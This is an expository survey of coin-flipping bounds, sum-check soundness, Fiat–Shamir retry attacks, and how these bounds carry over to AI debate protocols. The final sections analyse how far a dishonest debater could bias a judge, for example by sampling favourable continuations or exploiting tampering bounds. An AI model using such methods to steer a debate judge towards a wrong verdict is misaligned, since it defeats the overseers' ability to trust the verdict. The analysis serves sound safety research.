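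The repetition fails because a player may be able to influence the outcome almost entirely in one direction. When each player sends a single random bit, fixing a player's bit at 1 raises the probability of verdict 1 exactly as much as fixing it at 0 raises the probability of verdict 0. With longer messages, one step can make verdict 0 much more likely, while even the best step towards verdict 1 may have a tiny effect. Friedgut conjectured in 2004 that a small coalition can still always force at least one of the two verdicts.

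Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved this with a coalition of order n/√(log n). Their adversary fixes players' messages to push the verdict towards 0 as long as some player can make a worthwhile difference. If the probability of verdict 1 becomes small enough, the players fixed so far form the coalition. If progress stops first, the remaining players together have little power to push the verdict towards 0, and at most √n players can then force verdict 1. Friedgut's note reduces the coalition to order n/(ε log n), where ε is the permitted probability of failure. For a fixed ε, this matches the order for single bits, so in one round longer messages increase the coalition needed for the general attack by at most a constant factor. The AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra wrote the note's proof after Friedgut suggested which tools to use, and he edited it lightly. Both papers are recent preprints.

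### Electing a leader

More rounds let a protocol tolerate many more dishonest players, but always fewer than half. Saks proved that no protocol can withstand n/2 dishonest players out of n, regardless of the number of rounds or the length of the messages. This follows from the two-party argument if we treat each half of the players as one party. In that argument the two halves speak in a fixed order, but the result still holds when the dishonest half can speak last in every round, because it can then do at least as well.

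Boppana and Narayanan came as close to this limit as possible, with a protocol that tolerates (1/2 − δ)n dishonest players for any δ > 0. The protocol is resilient in the weak sense, which only requires each verdict to keep some fixed positive probability.

*Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (2015) notes that nearly all multi-round protocols first elect a leader, who then tosses the coin alone. An honest leader's toss is fair, so if the leader is honest with probability γ, each outcome has probability at least γ/2.

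Feige's lightest-bin protocol is one way to hold the election. Each player picks a bin at random and announces it. The players in the bin with the fewest occupants advance to the next round, and the rest drop out. Dishonest players can see which bins the honest players chose, but if too many dishonest players choose the same bin, it is no longer the lightest.

Suppose 400,000 of a million players are dishonest and there are 100 bins. About 6,000 honest players land in each bin, and the chance that any bin gets fewer than 5,700 is about half a percent. Otherwise, since the lightest bin holds at most the average of 10,000 players, at most 4,300 dishonest players survive in it. Their share rises from 40% to at most 43%, while the number of players falls by a factor of at least 100.

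With more bins, the number of players shrinks much faster. Each round can reduce it to roughly a power of its logarithm, so the number of rounds grows like log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is at most 1. For a million players, the successive base-2 logarithms are about 19.9, 4.3, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.1, so log* n is 5. Feige, and separately Russell and Zuckerman, designed protocols that tolerate a constant fraction of dishonest players in log* n + O(1) rounds, where O(1) means a fixed number of extra rounds. In round i, each player sends on the order of log⁽ⁱ⁾ n bits, where log⁽ⁱ⁾ means the logarithm taken i times. If players may send only one bit per round, the known protocols with this tolerance take on the order of log n rounds.

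### Why a few rounds are not enough

Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that these protocols are close to the best possible. In any k-round protocol where each player sends one bit per round, a coalition of order n/log⁽ᵏ⁾ n can force some verdict with probability 0.99. Such a protocol therefore needs at least log* n − O(1) rounds to withstand even 1% dishonest players. Russell, Saks and Zuckerman had proved in 2002 that coalitions of order n/log⁽²ᵏ⁻¹⁾ n, which are larger when k > 1, can do the same.

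1% of the players can still force a verdict when messages are slightly longer, with players sending (log⁽ⁱ⁾ n)^0.99 bits in round i, if there are at most log* n − O(1) rounds. The protocols of Feige and of Russell and Zuckerman use only slightly more communication.

The two-round case contains most of the proof. The adversary wants verdict 1, which has a probability of at least 0.01 when everyone plays honestly. It must choose its whole coalition before the first round, but which players will be useful in the second round depends on what happens in the first.

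1. **Fix the first-round messages.** What remains is an ordinary one-round rule. For at least 0.9% of possible first rounds, that rule gives verdict 1 with probability above 0.001. Keep only these rules.
2. **Find a shared coalition for the second round.** A single set of order n/log log n players works for 99% of the rules, except that each rule also needs its own short list of h = (log n)^0.001 "heavy" players. With the heavy players added, the set can make verdict 1 at least 99.9% likely.
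3. **Make suitable first rounds common.** First rounds that lead to one of these rules have a probability of only about 0.008. Add order n/log n players, chosen by the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem, to raise this to 0.999.
4. **Narrow down the heavy players.** At first, any of the n players might be first on the list, or second, and so on. Take one position on the list and split its candidates in half. For some split, one half contains the right player with probability of at least 0.49. Discard the other half, and add another n/log n players to raise the probability back to 0.999. Repeat until each position has at most n/(log n)^1000 candidates.
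5. **Corrupt all the remaining candidates.** Whichever heavy players the second round requires are then already in the coalition, and verdict 1 has a probability of at least 0.999 × 0.999, which is more than 0.99.

The shared set in step 2 comes from a partly random procedure. If some player is decisive with probability at least 2/h, the procedure adds it to the heavy list. Each such player raises the probability of verdict 1 by at least 1/h, so this happens at most h times. Otherwise, the procedure adds a random player. In that case, the Fourier argument shows that the players' decisive probabilities add up to at least order log h, so a random player raises the probability of verdict 1 by order (log h)/n on average. Order n/log h random players are therefore enough, and log h is of order log log n. For any one rule, nearly every random set of this size works, so some single set works for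 nearly all the rules.

The halving in step 4 takes fewer than (log n)^0.002 repetitions, each using on the order of n/log n players. Step 5 has fewer than n/(log n)^999 candidates. Both totals are small compared with the shared set, so the size of that set determines the final bound of n/log log n. For k rounds, the same proof works by induction, with the result for k − 1 rounds replacing the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem.

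For two rounds of single bits, Chattopadhyay and colleagues also constructed a better protocol, which tolerates on the order of n/((log n)(log log n)²) dishonest players. Players form teams of log n members so that each team has enough bits to choose a bin. The teams in the lightest bin use an Ajtai–Linial rule in the second round. The attack needs far more players than this protocol tolerates. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that the attack has more room for improvement than the protocol, and they identify a conjecture that would reduce the number of players it needs to n/log n, up to factors of log log n. Under the conjecture, one coalition could bias many rules at once by sending the same messages for all of them, whereas in their proof the coalition's messages depend on the rule.

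### Protocols with many possible outcomes

A protocol may have to produce a long random number or the name of a leader instead of one bit. For a one-round protocol f with many outcomes, Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the multi-output influence of player i as the probability that flipping its bit changes the outcome:

Iᵢ(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)].

This does not measure whether the change favours anyone. A player might alter a lottery often and still never win it.

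Their main inequality is that the Iᵢ add up to at least the Shannon entropy of the outcome, a measure of its unpredictability in bits. To prove it, they consider, for each outcome y, the rule that gives 1 if the outcome is y and 0 otherwise. If y has probability q, then by a classical inequality the players' probabilities of being decisive for this rule add up to at least 2q log(1/q). Summing over all outcomes counts every change twice, once for the outcome that a flip removes and once for the one that replaces it. The Iᵢ therefore add up to at least half the total, Σ q log(1/q), which is the entropy. If a million players choose uniformly among a million prizes, the entropy is about 20 bits, so some player changes the result with probability at least 1 in 50,000.

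The adversary adds such players one at a time until, for most honest messages, it can choose among several outcomes. It then picks a set of outcomes that nearly always includes one of its options. For an output of m bits, on the order of n/m dishonest players can confine the result to a small fixed fraction of all outcomes with probability 0.99. When m is at least (log n)², a one-round protocol can tolerate a number of dishonest players of the same order. Half of the players use a resilient rule to select a block of m players from the other half, and that block's bits are the output. Most blocks contain no dishonest players if there are far fewer than n/m of them.

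One-round leader election tolerates fewer dishonest players. An adversary who corrupts on the order of n log log n / log n players can make one of them win with probability 0.99. The adversary repeatedly halves the list of possible winners, as in step 4 above, and then corrupts everyone left on it.

### Corruption during the protocol

All the limits so far assume that the adversary chooses which players to corrupt before the protocol starts. If it can choose them during the protocol, electing a leader is useless, because the adversary can wait for the election result and then control the coin flip by corrupting only the winner.

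Majority voting has no such weak point. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) shows that after a one-round vote among n players, all players end up with the same coin with at least some constant probability, even if up to ½√n of the players are dishonest and chosen adaptively. For a million players, that allows 500 corruptions.

Ben-Or and Linial conjectured that no protocol could tolerate many more dishonest players than majority does, and Haitner and Karidi-Heller proved it in 2020. However many rounds a protocol has and however long its messages are, an adaptive adversary can force one of the two verdicts by corrupting √n players, up to logarithmic factors. The probability that the attack fails tends to zero as n grows. The adversary cannot always choose which verdict to force, as in the example where nobody may send 0.

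Their attack uses the expected-outcome sequence X. Take a protocol in which each player speaks once and no message can lower X by more than 1/√n. Before each message, the adversary calculates v, the variance of the jump that an honest message would cause. It corrupts the speaker with probability √v/ε³, where ε is a small target error. A corrupted speaker still chooses at random, but the adversary multiplies the probability of each message by 1 + J/√v, where J is the jump that message causes. (If v is below 1/n, the adversary uses 1/√n in place of √v in both formulas.)

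This raises X by v/ε³ on average at each message. X starts at 1/2 and cannot exceed 1, so the v's add up to at most ε³/2 on average, compared with 1/4 in an honest fair coin flip. The attack leaves too little random movement to carry X down to 0, so X almost always ends at 1. Haitner and Karidi-Heller extend the attack to protocols with larger jumps and to players who speak many times. In those protocols, a harsher attack would push the transcript so far from honest play that the rest of it would be hard to analyse.

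The logarithmic factors matter in practice. For the simple case above, the bound on the expected number of corruptions is √n(1 + 1/ε³), and the paper sets ε = 1/log log n. With a million players, ε is about 0.23 and the bound is about 81,000, compared with √n = 1,000.

### Comparing the limits

For each kind of protocol, the table gives the order of the number of dishonest participants that some known protocol tolerates and of the number that is enough to control every protocol of that kind. The figures in brackets are for n = 1,000,000. They omit constant factors and, in the last row, logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing growth rates but not as safety margins.

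| Rounds | Message length | Adversary chooses players | Some protocol tolerates | Enough to force a verdict in any protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | beforehand | n/(log n)² (2,500) | n/log n (50,000) |
| 1 | any | beforehand | n/(log n)² (2,500) | n/log n (50,000) |
| 2 | 1 bit per round | beforehand | n/((log n)(log log n)²) (2,700) | n/log log n (230,000) |
| order log n | 1 bit per round | beforehand | a constant fraction of n | n/2 (500,000) |
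| log* n + O(1) | order log⁽ⁱ⁾ n bits in round i | beforehand | a constant fraction of n | n/2 (500,000) |
| any | any | beforehand | (1/2 − δ)n (just under 500,000) | n/2 (500,000) |
| any | any | during the protocol | √n (1,000) | √n (1,000) |

The omitted constants can be enormous. In the k-round theorem of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the coalition has size 10⁷ · n/(γ log⁽ᵏ⁾ n), where γ < 1/4 is the permitted probability of failure. For a million players this is larger than the whole group, so the theorem gives no useful bound. Even for one round, the stated bound falls below n only when n exceeds 2 to the power of 40 million. The number of dishonest players actually needed may be far smaller, but for a protocol of realistic size one has to calculate it directly. For the majority vote, about 2,300 dishonest players in a million are enough.

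## Keeping a dishonest prover away from the verifier's random challenges

Coin-flipping bounds limit the influence of dishonest players who help generate the random bits. In an interactive proof, the verifier is honest and can toss its own coins, so the prover has no part in generating the randomness. The prover must also commit to each message before it sees the next random challenge. In the 1992 sum-check protocol, for example, these restrictions leave a dishonest prover little influence.

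### The sum-check protocol

The verifier wants to know the sum of a polynomial p over all 2ⁿ ways of setting its n variables to 0 or 1. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field F, such as the remainders after division by a prime number. Let d be the highest power to which any one variable appears in p. The prover claims that the sum is v, and the two proceed as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial q̂(X) in one variable. An honest prover sends q(X), the sum of p(X, x₂, …, xₙ) over all 0/1 values of x₂, …, xₙ.
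2. The verifier checks that q̂ has degree at most d and that q̂(0) + q̂(1) = v. If not, it rejects.
3. The verifier picks a random element r₁ of F and sends it to the prover.
4. The prover now has to defend a smaller claim, that p(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ) sums to q̂(r₁). They repeat steps 1 to 3 for this claim, which has one variable fewer.
5. After n rounds, no variables remain. The verifier calculates p(r₁, …, rₙ) itself and accepts if the result matches the last claimed value.

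With 20 variables, the verifier reads 20 short polynomials and evaluates p once, instead of adding up about a million values.

A true claim always passes. Suppose that v is wrong. The prover cannot send the true q, because q(0) + q(1) is the correct sum and the check in step 2 would fail. It has to send some other q̂, and then q̂ − q is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d roots. If r₁ is one of those roots, q̂(r₁) = q(r₁), so the smaller claim is true and the prover can be honest from then on. Otherwise, the smaller claim is false as well. A claim that is still false after the last round fails in step 5. The prover therefore wins only if a challenge hits a root in at least one of n rounds, each with a probability of at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. Adding these up gives

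soundness error ≤ nd/|F|.

*A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) gives this sum over rounds as the usual analysis. For n = 20, d = 3 and a field of about 2³¹ elements, the bound is 60/2³¹, or about 3 in 100 million. Since an honest prover never gets a false claim accepted, this also bounds a dishonest prover's influence.

A false claim can carry over from one round to the next. For example, the correct sum of p(x, y) = x²y + 2x over x and y in {0, 1}, modulo 101, is 5, but the prover claims 6. The true first polynomial is X² + 4X. The prover instead sends X² + 4X + 38(X − 2)(X − 3), which passes the check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6 modulo 101. If the verifier picks 2 or 3, the two polynomials agree and the prover escapes detection. If the verifier picks 7, the prover has to defend the claim that p(7, 0) + p(7, 1) is 29, when the true value is 77. The prover gets one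 more chance in the second round, so it wins with probability at most 4/101.

The additive bound for long protocols gives the same figure. While the current claim is false, the probability of acceptance is zero if the prover plays honestly from then on. Sending a false polynomial raises this probability to at most d/|F|, and the prover sends n polynomials, so the increases add up to at most nd/|F|. After each polynomial, the verifier's random challenge moves the probability to 0 or 1, so the challenges cause nearly all the changes in it.

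Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, checked the proof of this bound with a computer proof assistant. They justify this by listing several published proof systems with faulty security analyses, including one whose stated cheating probability was lower than the true value.

### When the prover has a share in the challenges

The proof depends on the prover not knowing a challenge when it chooses its polynomial. If it knows one in advance, and d is at least 2, it can send a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at that point. A verifier that reuses a challenge therefore loses all protection.

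A prover with only partial control over the challenges does less damage. Suppose each challenge is within δ of uniform, meaning the prover can never raise the probability of any set of challenges by more than δ, whatever has happened so far. The chance of hitting a root is at most d/|F| + δ per round. In any protocol with r challenges, replacing the biased challenges with uniform ones, one at a time, changes the probability of acceptance by at most δ each time, so the bias adds at most rδ to the soundness error.

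This can still be large compared with a very small error. In the example with 20 variables, δ = 10⁻⁶ raises the bound to about 2 in 100,000, roughly 700 times the original. Keeping the bound within twice the original requires δ to be at most d/|F|, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹.

Limiting the factor by which the prover can raise a probability is more useful for rare events. If the prover can multiply the probability of any set of challenges by at most K, each round's chance of hitting a root is at most Kd/|F|, and the sum-check error grows at most K-fold. With K = 1,000, the error is at most about 3 in 100,000.

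In other protocols, the factor K has to cover the whole sequence of challenges. Suppose the verifier runs a test with error 1/2 forty times and the prover has to pass every time. If K is 1.5 in each run, the prover passes one run with probability up to 0.75 and all forty with probability up to 0.75⁴⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. With unbiased challenges, the probability of passing all forty would be about 1 in 10¹², so the overall factor is 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million.

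At the other extreme, the challenge is a + b, and the verifier announces a before the prover announces b. The prover speaks last and so controls the sum, as with the exclusive OR. It can make the sum a root, so every false claim passes. If the prover has to announce b first, the soundness error is the same as when the verifier chooses the challenge alone.

### Ways to make the challenges

Having the verifier flip its own coins gives the best soundness and adds only one short message per round. But the verifier has to be present throughout, and the prover has to trust it to choose at random. That trust matters in zero-knowledge proofs, which should reveal nothing to the verifier except that the claim is true, because a dishonest verifier might choose challenges that extract a secret. In *The Round Complexity of Two-Party Random Selection*, Sanghvi and Vadhan (2008) mention these proofs as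 one use for randomness that both parties produce together.

The prover and verifier can use commitments to produce the random challenge jointly. After the prover sends its polynomial, the verifier commits to a random a, the prover replies with a random b, and the verifier opens its commitment. The challenge is a + b. The prover chooses b without knowing a, and the verifier cannot change a after seeing b. A prover that quits gains nothing, because the verifier rejects. However, the verifier learns the challenge first and could refuse to continue if it dislikes the result.

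Each challenge now takes three messages, and at least one side's protection depends on cryptography. If a prover with enough computing power could read a from the commitment, the proof has only computational soundness. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), whose single-prover proofs can also draw on human judgment, defines computational soundness as security against provers that run in polynomial time. Statistical soundness covers provers with unlimited computing power. A perfectly hiding commitment preserves statistical soundness, but then a verifier with enough computing power could change a after seeing b.

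### Random selection without cryptography

Two parties with unlimited computing power cannot produce a fair bit, but they can produce a long random string that neither controls completely. Sanghvi and Vadhan describe a protocol by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Linial. In its simplest form, Alice randomly divides all possible strings into two halves. Bob picks a half at random and divides it again, and they continue until one string remains. A refined version takes 2n messages for an n-bit string. If a set contains a fraction μ of all strings, the result falls in that set with probability at most O(√μ), even if one party is dishonest.

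In every protocol, at least one party can cheat to reach a given set of outcomes with probability at least √μ, where μ is the set's probability under honest play. Let a and b be the highest probabilities of that set that Alice and Bob can each achieve by cheating alone. The bound follows from ab ≥ μ, which we can prove by working up the protocol tree from the leaves. At a leaf, all three numbers are 0 or all three are 1. At a node where Alice moves, a is the largest of the children's values, while b and μ are averages. So ab is at least the average of the children's products, which is at least μ. The same argument works at Bob's nodes.

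For sum-check, this greatly increases both the soundness error and the number of messages. The roots make up about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ of the field, and the square root of that fraction is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. Over 20 rounds, ignoring the constant factor, the soundness error rises from 3 in 100 million to about 7 in 10,000. The protocol also needs 62 messages for each 31-bit challenge, or 1,240 in total. A field of about 2⁶² elements would reduce the error to about 2 in 100 million but double the number of messages.

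An unequal split suits a proof system better. In a two-message protocol from Sanghvi and Vadhan, one party sends a random list of possible outcomes and the other picks one at random. Suppose the verifier sends 1,000 field elements and the prover picks the challenge from them. A dishonest prover has 1,000 chances of finding a root instead of one, so the soundness error grows at most 1,000-fold. A dishonest verifier can put any challenge on the list, but an honest prover picks it with probability 1/1,000. By the product rule, neither figure can improve unless the other gets worse.

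Sanghvi and Vadhan also reduced the number of messages to about 2 log* n for an n-bit string, and proved that roughly log* n are necessary. In the main step, each party sends m random strings, and the m² sums of one string from each party become the new set of candidates. With high probability, a set that made up a fraction μ of the old candidates makes up little more than μ of the new ones, even if one party cheats. In one version, one party can raise the probability of any set of challenges by at most a factor of 1 + γ, for any small γ > 0. If that party is the prover, the soundness error hardly grows, but the honest prover gets much weaker protection. For γ = 0.1, a dishonest verifier can raise the probability of some set of challenges by at least 0.9.

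The savings appear only for very long strings. For a 31-bit challenge, under the proof's parameters, each party must send 29,791 numbers, which reduces the candidates from about 2.1 billion to about 0.9 billion.

### Larger fields and repetition

When the verifier generates the random challenges, it can make the error as small as it likes. Doubling the length of the field elements from 31 to 62 bits reduces the sum-check error from 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷, but makes arithmetic slower and messages longer.

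Repetition also works for protocols that have no field to enlarge. Reducing an error of 1/2 to about 10⁻¹² takes 40 runs with fresh challenges, or 40 times the work. If an honest prover passes each run with probability 0.99, it passes all 40 only about 67% of the time, so the verifier has to allow a few failures. Sum-check avoids this problem because true claims always pass. Running it twice gives an error of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is somewhat worse than the error from doubling the length of the field elements, and both methods use a similar amount of communication.

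Neither remedy helps if the prover can choose the challenges outright. It then passes every run, in a field of any size.

### Challenges from a hash function

Many systems do without a live verifier. In the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover computes each challenge by hashing the transcript so far, and anyone can check the finished proof later. This works only for public-coin proofs, in which the verifier sends only random values. It would not work for Marla's tasting test, because Arthur has to keep his coin toss hidden until she answers.

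Security proofs usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, which returns a fresh random value for every new input. The prover still cannot predict a challenge before it fixes its message, but it can discard an unfavourable challenge, change the message and try again. If each challenge is favourable with probability ε, Q tries produce a favourable one with probability at most Qε.

A prover that computes the challenges with a hash function can hide failed attempts that a live verifier would see. In the sum-check example, the prover hits a root after about 700 million tries on average, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. An error probability of 3 in 100 million may be acceptable with a live verifier, but it gives almost no protection when the prover can retry in private. To keep the probability of successful cheating below 2⁻⁴⁰ after 2⁸⁰ tries, the field needs about 2¹²² elements.

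With several rounds, a cheating prover can need far fewer tries than the overall soundness error implies. Suppose a protocol consists of 40 successive runs of a public-coin test with error 1/2, and the prover can vary its message in each run. The prover tries messages for the first run until the hash gives a favourable challenge, then keeps that message and moves on to the second run. Each run takes two tries on average, so about 80 tries defeat a protocol with a soundness error of 10⁻¹². If a single hash determined all 40 challenges after the prover had fixed its messages for all 40 runs, the prover would need about 10¹² tries.

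In *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)*, Attema, Fehr and Klooß (2023) explain that with μ challenges, a dishonest prover who makes Q tries can multiply the error by roughly Q^μ in general. Successive repetition comes close to this worst case.

Round-by-round soundness rules out such attacks. It requires classifying each partial transcript of a false claim as doomed or not doomed. The empty transcript is doomed, and the verifier rejects any complete transcript that is still doomed. Whatever the prover sends after a doomed transcript, the verifier's next challenge makes the transcript no longer doomed with probability at most ε. A prover that makes Q tries then succeeds with probability only about Qε, however many rounds there are. Sum-check meets this condition with ε = d/|F|, because a transcript is doomed exactly when the current claim is false.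 Forty runs of a test with error 1/2 meet it only with ε = 1/2.

Attema and colleagues prove a similar result for special-sound protocols, in which anyone who collects enough accepting transcripts with suitably different challenges can compute the secret that the prover claims to know. In these protocols, a prover who makes Q tries multiplies the probability of convincing the verifier without knowing the secret by at most Q + 1.

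The limit on the prover's gain can disappear when such a protocol runs several times in parallel. Attema and colleagues describe an attack that again gains a factor of order Q^μ for a fixed number of rounds and copies. The same idea works against two parallel copies of sum-check. The prover searches for a root for the first copy in round 1 and for the second copy in round 2. With 31-bit field elements, this takes about 1.4 billion tries, only twice as many as for one copy. Attacking a single copy with 62-bit elements would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ tries. Against a live verifier, adding a second copy helps nearly as much as using the larger field, but when a hash function supplies the challenges, only the larger field helps much.

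A real hash function is not a random oracle. *Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat-Shamir* calls it a longstanding open question how to construct hash functions that make the transformation sound, although the method has survived three decades of practical use. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues count sum-check among the few proof systems that can be proved secure without the random oracle. They also report a mistake in several implementations, which followed a description that left certain values out of the hash. If the hash does not cover a value, the prover may be able to change it after seeing the challenge.

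### Do coin-flipping bounds apply to a given proof system?

The following questions settle whether coin-flipping bounds apply and, if they don't, which calculation to use instead.

1. Does anyone except the verifier contribute to the challenges? If the verifier tosses all the coins and reveals each challenge only after the prover has fixed its message, coin-flipping bounds do not apply. The soundness error is enough.
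2. Can the prover see or predict part of a challenge before it sends its message? If so, that part is no longer random for the prover, and the soundness error has to be recalculated with the prover choosing its best reply to it.
3. Do the prover and one other party produce the challenge together, with every message public and no limit on computing power? For a single bit, one of them can always force a result. For a longer string, the limits on random selection apply, and the prover's possible bias has to be added to the soundness error as δ or K. The same question arises in debates where the two debaters produce a shared random number.
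4. Do many parties contribute, some of whom may side with the prover? If the challenge is a single bit, the full-information limits for collective coin flipping apply, such as those of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. For a longer challenge, the probability that matters is that of hitting the prover's favourable set.
5. Does the protocol hide contributions with commitments? If so, limits for the full-information model do not apply, but those based on quitting early may. They do not help a prover who loses by quitting.
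6. Does a hash function produce the challenges? Then the prover's advantage comes from retrying, and the relevant figure is the number of tries it can afford multiplied by the round-by-round error.

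## Checking which coin-flipping bounds apply to arguments

In a proof system, it is usually clear which bits are random and who chose them, but a debate may have no random bits. The honest debater gives its best true argument, the other side replies, and a judge decides. Coin-flipping theorems can still apply, because many of them depend only on how messages affect the verdict, not on what the messages contain. But debates break several of the theorems' conditions. The papers that prove these theorems do not apply them to debates, so any conclusion about arguments is an inference from the theorems' stated conditions.

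### Six assumptions

The theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial requires each player's bit to be independent of everyone else's. Debaters answer each other, so a debate violates this condition almost immediately. In the formal model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, each message depends on the question and on everything both sides said in earlier rounds.

Honest players in a coin flip also choose their messages at random, but an honest debater may give the same argument every time. This difference matters less than it seems, because random messages affect the bounds only by making the verdict uncertain.

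Theorems that guarantee a cheat some influence apply only when the outcome could go either way under honest play. The variance bound and the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem express this condition through the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the two outcomes under honest play. The factor is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.21 if honest play gives the right verdict 70% of the time, about 0.01 at 99%, and zero at 100%. Haitner and Karidi-Heller remark that almost any random process with an uncertain yes-or-no outcome hides some form of coin flip. This doesn't cover a debate that the truth always wins, because its outcome is certain.

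The theorems also treat the verdict as a fixed, known function of the transcript. A written rule or a computer program meets this condition. A human judge might rule differently on the same transcript on different days, so the transcript may determine only the probability of each verdict.

A coin flip has no right answer, so bias in either direction is harmful, whereas in a debate only bias towards the wrong verdict is. Several coin-flipping theorems guarantee that a coalition can force one of the two outcomes but don't specify which, and in a debate that outcome could be the right verdict.

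Finally, a debate has a judge whom everyone trusts and who can look some things up, whereas nobody in the full-information model can check anything on behalf of the group.

The two round-by-round bounds need very few of these assumptions because they depend only on how each message changes the expected outcome X. They hold whether the messages are essays or bits, as long as the honest strategies and the judge's rule are fixed. If the judge's ruling is partly random, it counts as the last step.

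### Longer messages and messages that depend on each other

Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Katznelson and Linial removed the restriction to single bits in 1992. *Influence in product spaces* (Grimmett, Janson and Norris, 2012) gives the exact conditions and proves the most general case, which the 1992 paper had asserted without explanation. The n messages must be independent, but they can come from any probability distribution, and the probability p of verdict 1 must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Some message is then decisive with probability at least c · p(1 − p) · log n / n, where c is a constant. A message is decisive if both verdicts still have a positive probability once all the other messages are known.

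This covers a panel of reviewers who write their reports without reading each other's. If the panel accepts a paper only when nobody objects, it works like the earlier protocol in which nobody may send 0. With 100 honest reviewers who each object with probability 1%, each reviewer's report decides the outcome 37% of the time. If one of the reviewers is dishonest, they can always get the paper rejected, but they can raise the probability of acceptance only from 0.366 to 0.370.

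How often a reviewer counts as decisive also depends on the definition of influence. If a reviewer replaced a report with a new one written at random, the verdict would change less than 1% of the time. *On The Influences of Variables on Boolean Functions in Product Spaces* (2009) points out that papers use at least three definitions of influence for messages like these.

The theorem gives no guarantee about what a debater can achieve by choosing its own message in mid-debate, even if we separate each reply from the randomness behind it. To do this, we give every turn its own independent random number and make the honest message a function of that number and the transcript so far. The verdict is then a function of independent numbers, so the theorem applies to them. But a number may be decisive only in combination with later numbers that the speaker does not know. In the exclusive OR of two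 bits, for example, each bit is always decisive, yet the first speaker has no influence.

Graham and Grimmett (2005), in *Influence and sharp-threshold theorems for monotonic measures*, allow some dependence between bits, under three conditions:

- Every combination of bits has a positive probability.
- Learning that some bits are 1 rather than 0 never makes another bit less likely to be 1.
- Changing a 0 to a 1 never changes the verdict from 1 to 0.

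Debates are likely to violate the second condition. If 1 represents a strong point in Alice's favour, it should often provoke Bob's best rebuttal, which makes the next point in her favour less likely.

Even where the conditions hold, the theorem concerns how much a message reveals about the verdict, not how far a dishonest sender can change it. It measures this as the probability of verdict 1 when a certain bit is 1 minus its probability when that bit is 0. In an example from Graham and Grimmett, a hidden probability is 1/3 or 2/3 with equal chance, each voter votes 1 with that probability, and the majority decides. With 101 voters, seeing a single vote for 1 rather than 0 raises the probability of verdict 1 by about 1/3, because the vote is evidence about the hidden probability. But a single vote decides the outcome only about once in 4,500 elections, and a dishonest voter cannot change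 the hidden probability.

*Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (Filmus, Hatami and colleagues, 2019) proves one result that holds for any dependence between bits. The coalition consists of everyone who sent a 1 in any of several independent honest runs. With probability above 1 − ε, these runs produce a coalition that can force some verdict with probability above 1 − ε. The number of runs needed is about 10 log(1/ε)/ε, or a few hundred for ε = 0.1, so the coalition is small only if 1s are rare, as objections might be in a large panel. Its members also change their bits after everyone else's are final, so the honest participants cannot respond.

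### Tampering bounds

Research on corrupted training data has produced bounds that fit debates more closely. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, describe an attacker who gets to choose each message with independent probability q. Earlier work by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had shown that such an attacker can raise the probability of verdict 1 from p by at least

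q · p(1 − p) / (1 − q(1 − p)),

which is never less than q · p(1 − p). The messages can have any length. The main proofs assume independent messages, but the attacks also work when later messages depend on earlier ones.

A debater controls its own turns, not a random selection of all turns. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) covers the case where cheating parties control their own turns. In its model, k of the m parties, chosen at random, cheat. If the transcript determines the verdict, these parties can raise the probability of verdict 1 from p to at least p^(1 − k/m), averaged over the choice of parties. Messages can be of any length and can depend on everything that came before.

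The attack extends one that Haitner and Omri studied for two parties, in which a cheater samples honest continuations until one ends in the verdict it wants. If a continuation leaves the verdict uncertain, the cheater keeps it with a probability equal to the chance that the verdict will be 1. A debater could do this if it could imitate the other side and predict the judge.

For two debaters, k/m is 1/2, so the average is at least √p. If honest play gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time, at least one debater could raise this to √0.3, or about 55%. If a dishonest debater can tamper with each of its messages only 20% of the time, k/m falls to 0.1 and the guaranteed average drops to about 34%.

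The debater with the power these figures describe may be the honest one, because anyone can lose a debate on purpose by conceding. By the product rule for two parties, the debaters' probabilities of reaching the wrong verdict, each cheating alone, multiply to at least 0.3. An honest debater who concedes reaches it with probability 1. The liar's probability then only has to be at least 0.3, which it already is when both debaters play honestly. So in any debate where a debater can concede, this bound does not show that the liar has any influence. Mahloujifar and colleagues do not discuss concessions, which rarely matter for training data.

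Randomness in the judge's ruling weakens the guarantee too. Suppose half of all honest transcripts lead to the wrong verdict with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.5, so the overall probability is still 0.3. The formula for uncertain outcomes guarantees an average of only 0.35, compared with 0.55 when the transcript determines the verdict. If every transcript gave a probability of 0.3, neither debater could change it.

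### A debate that the truth always wins

Irving and colleagues describe a debate about the number of primes in a huge range. Alice states the total and the count for each half. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false, and Bob points it out. Alice splits that half again, and so on, until the dispute concerns a single number. The judge checks that Alice's figures add up at each step, then checks whether the last number is prime.

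There are six primes from 0 to 15. If Alice claims seven, the debate could go as follows:

| Range that Bob disputes | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

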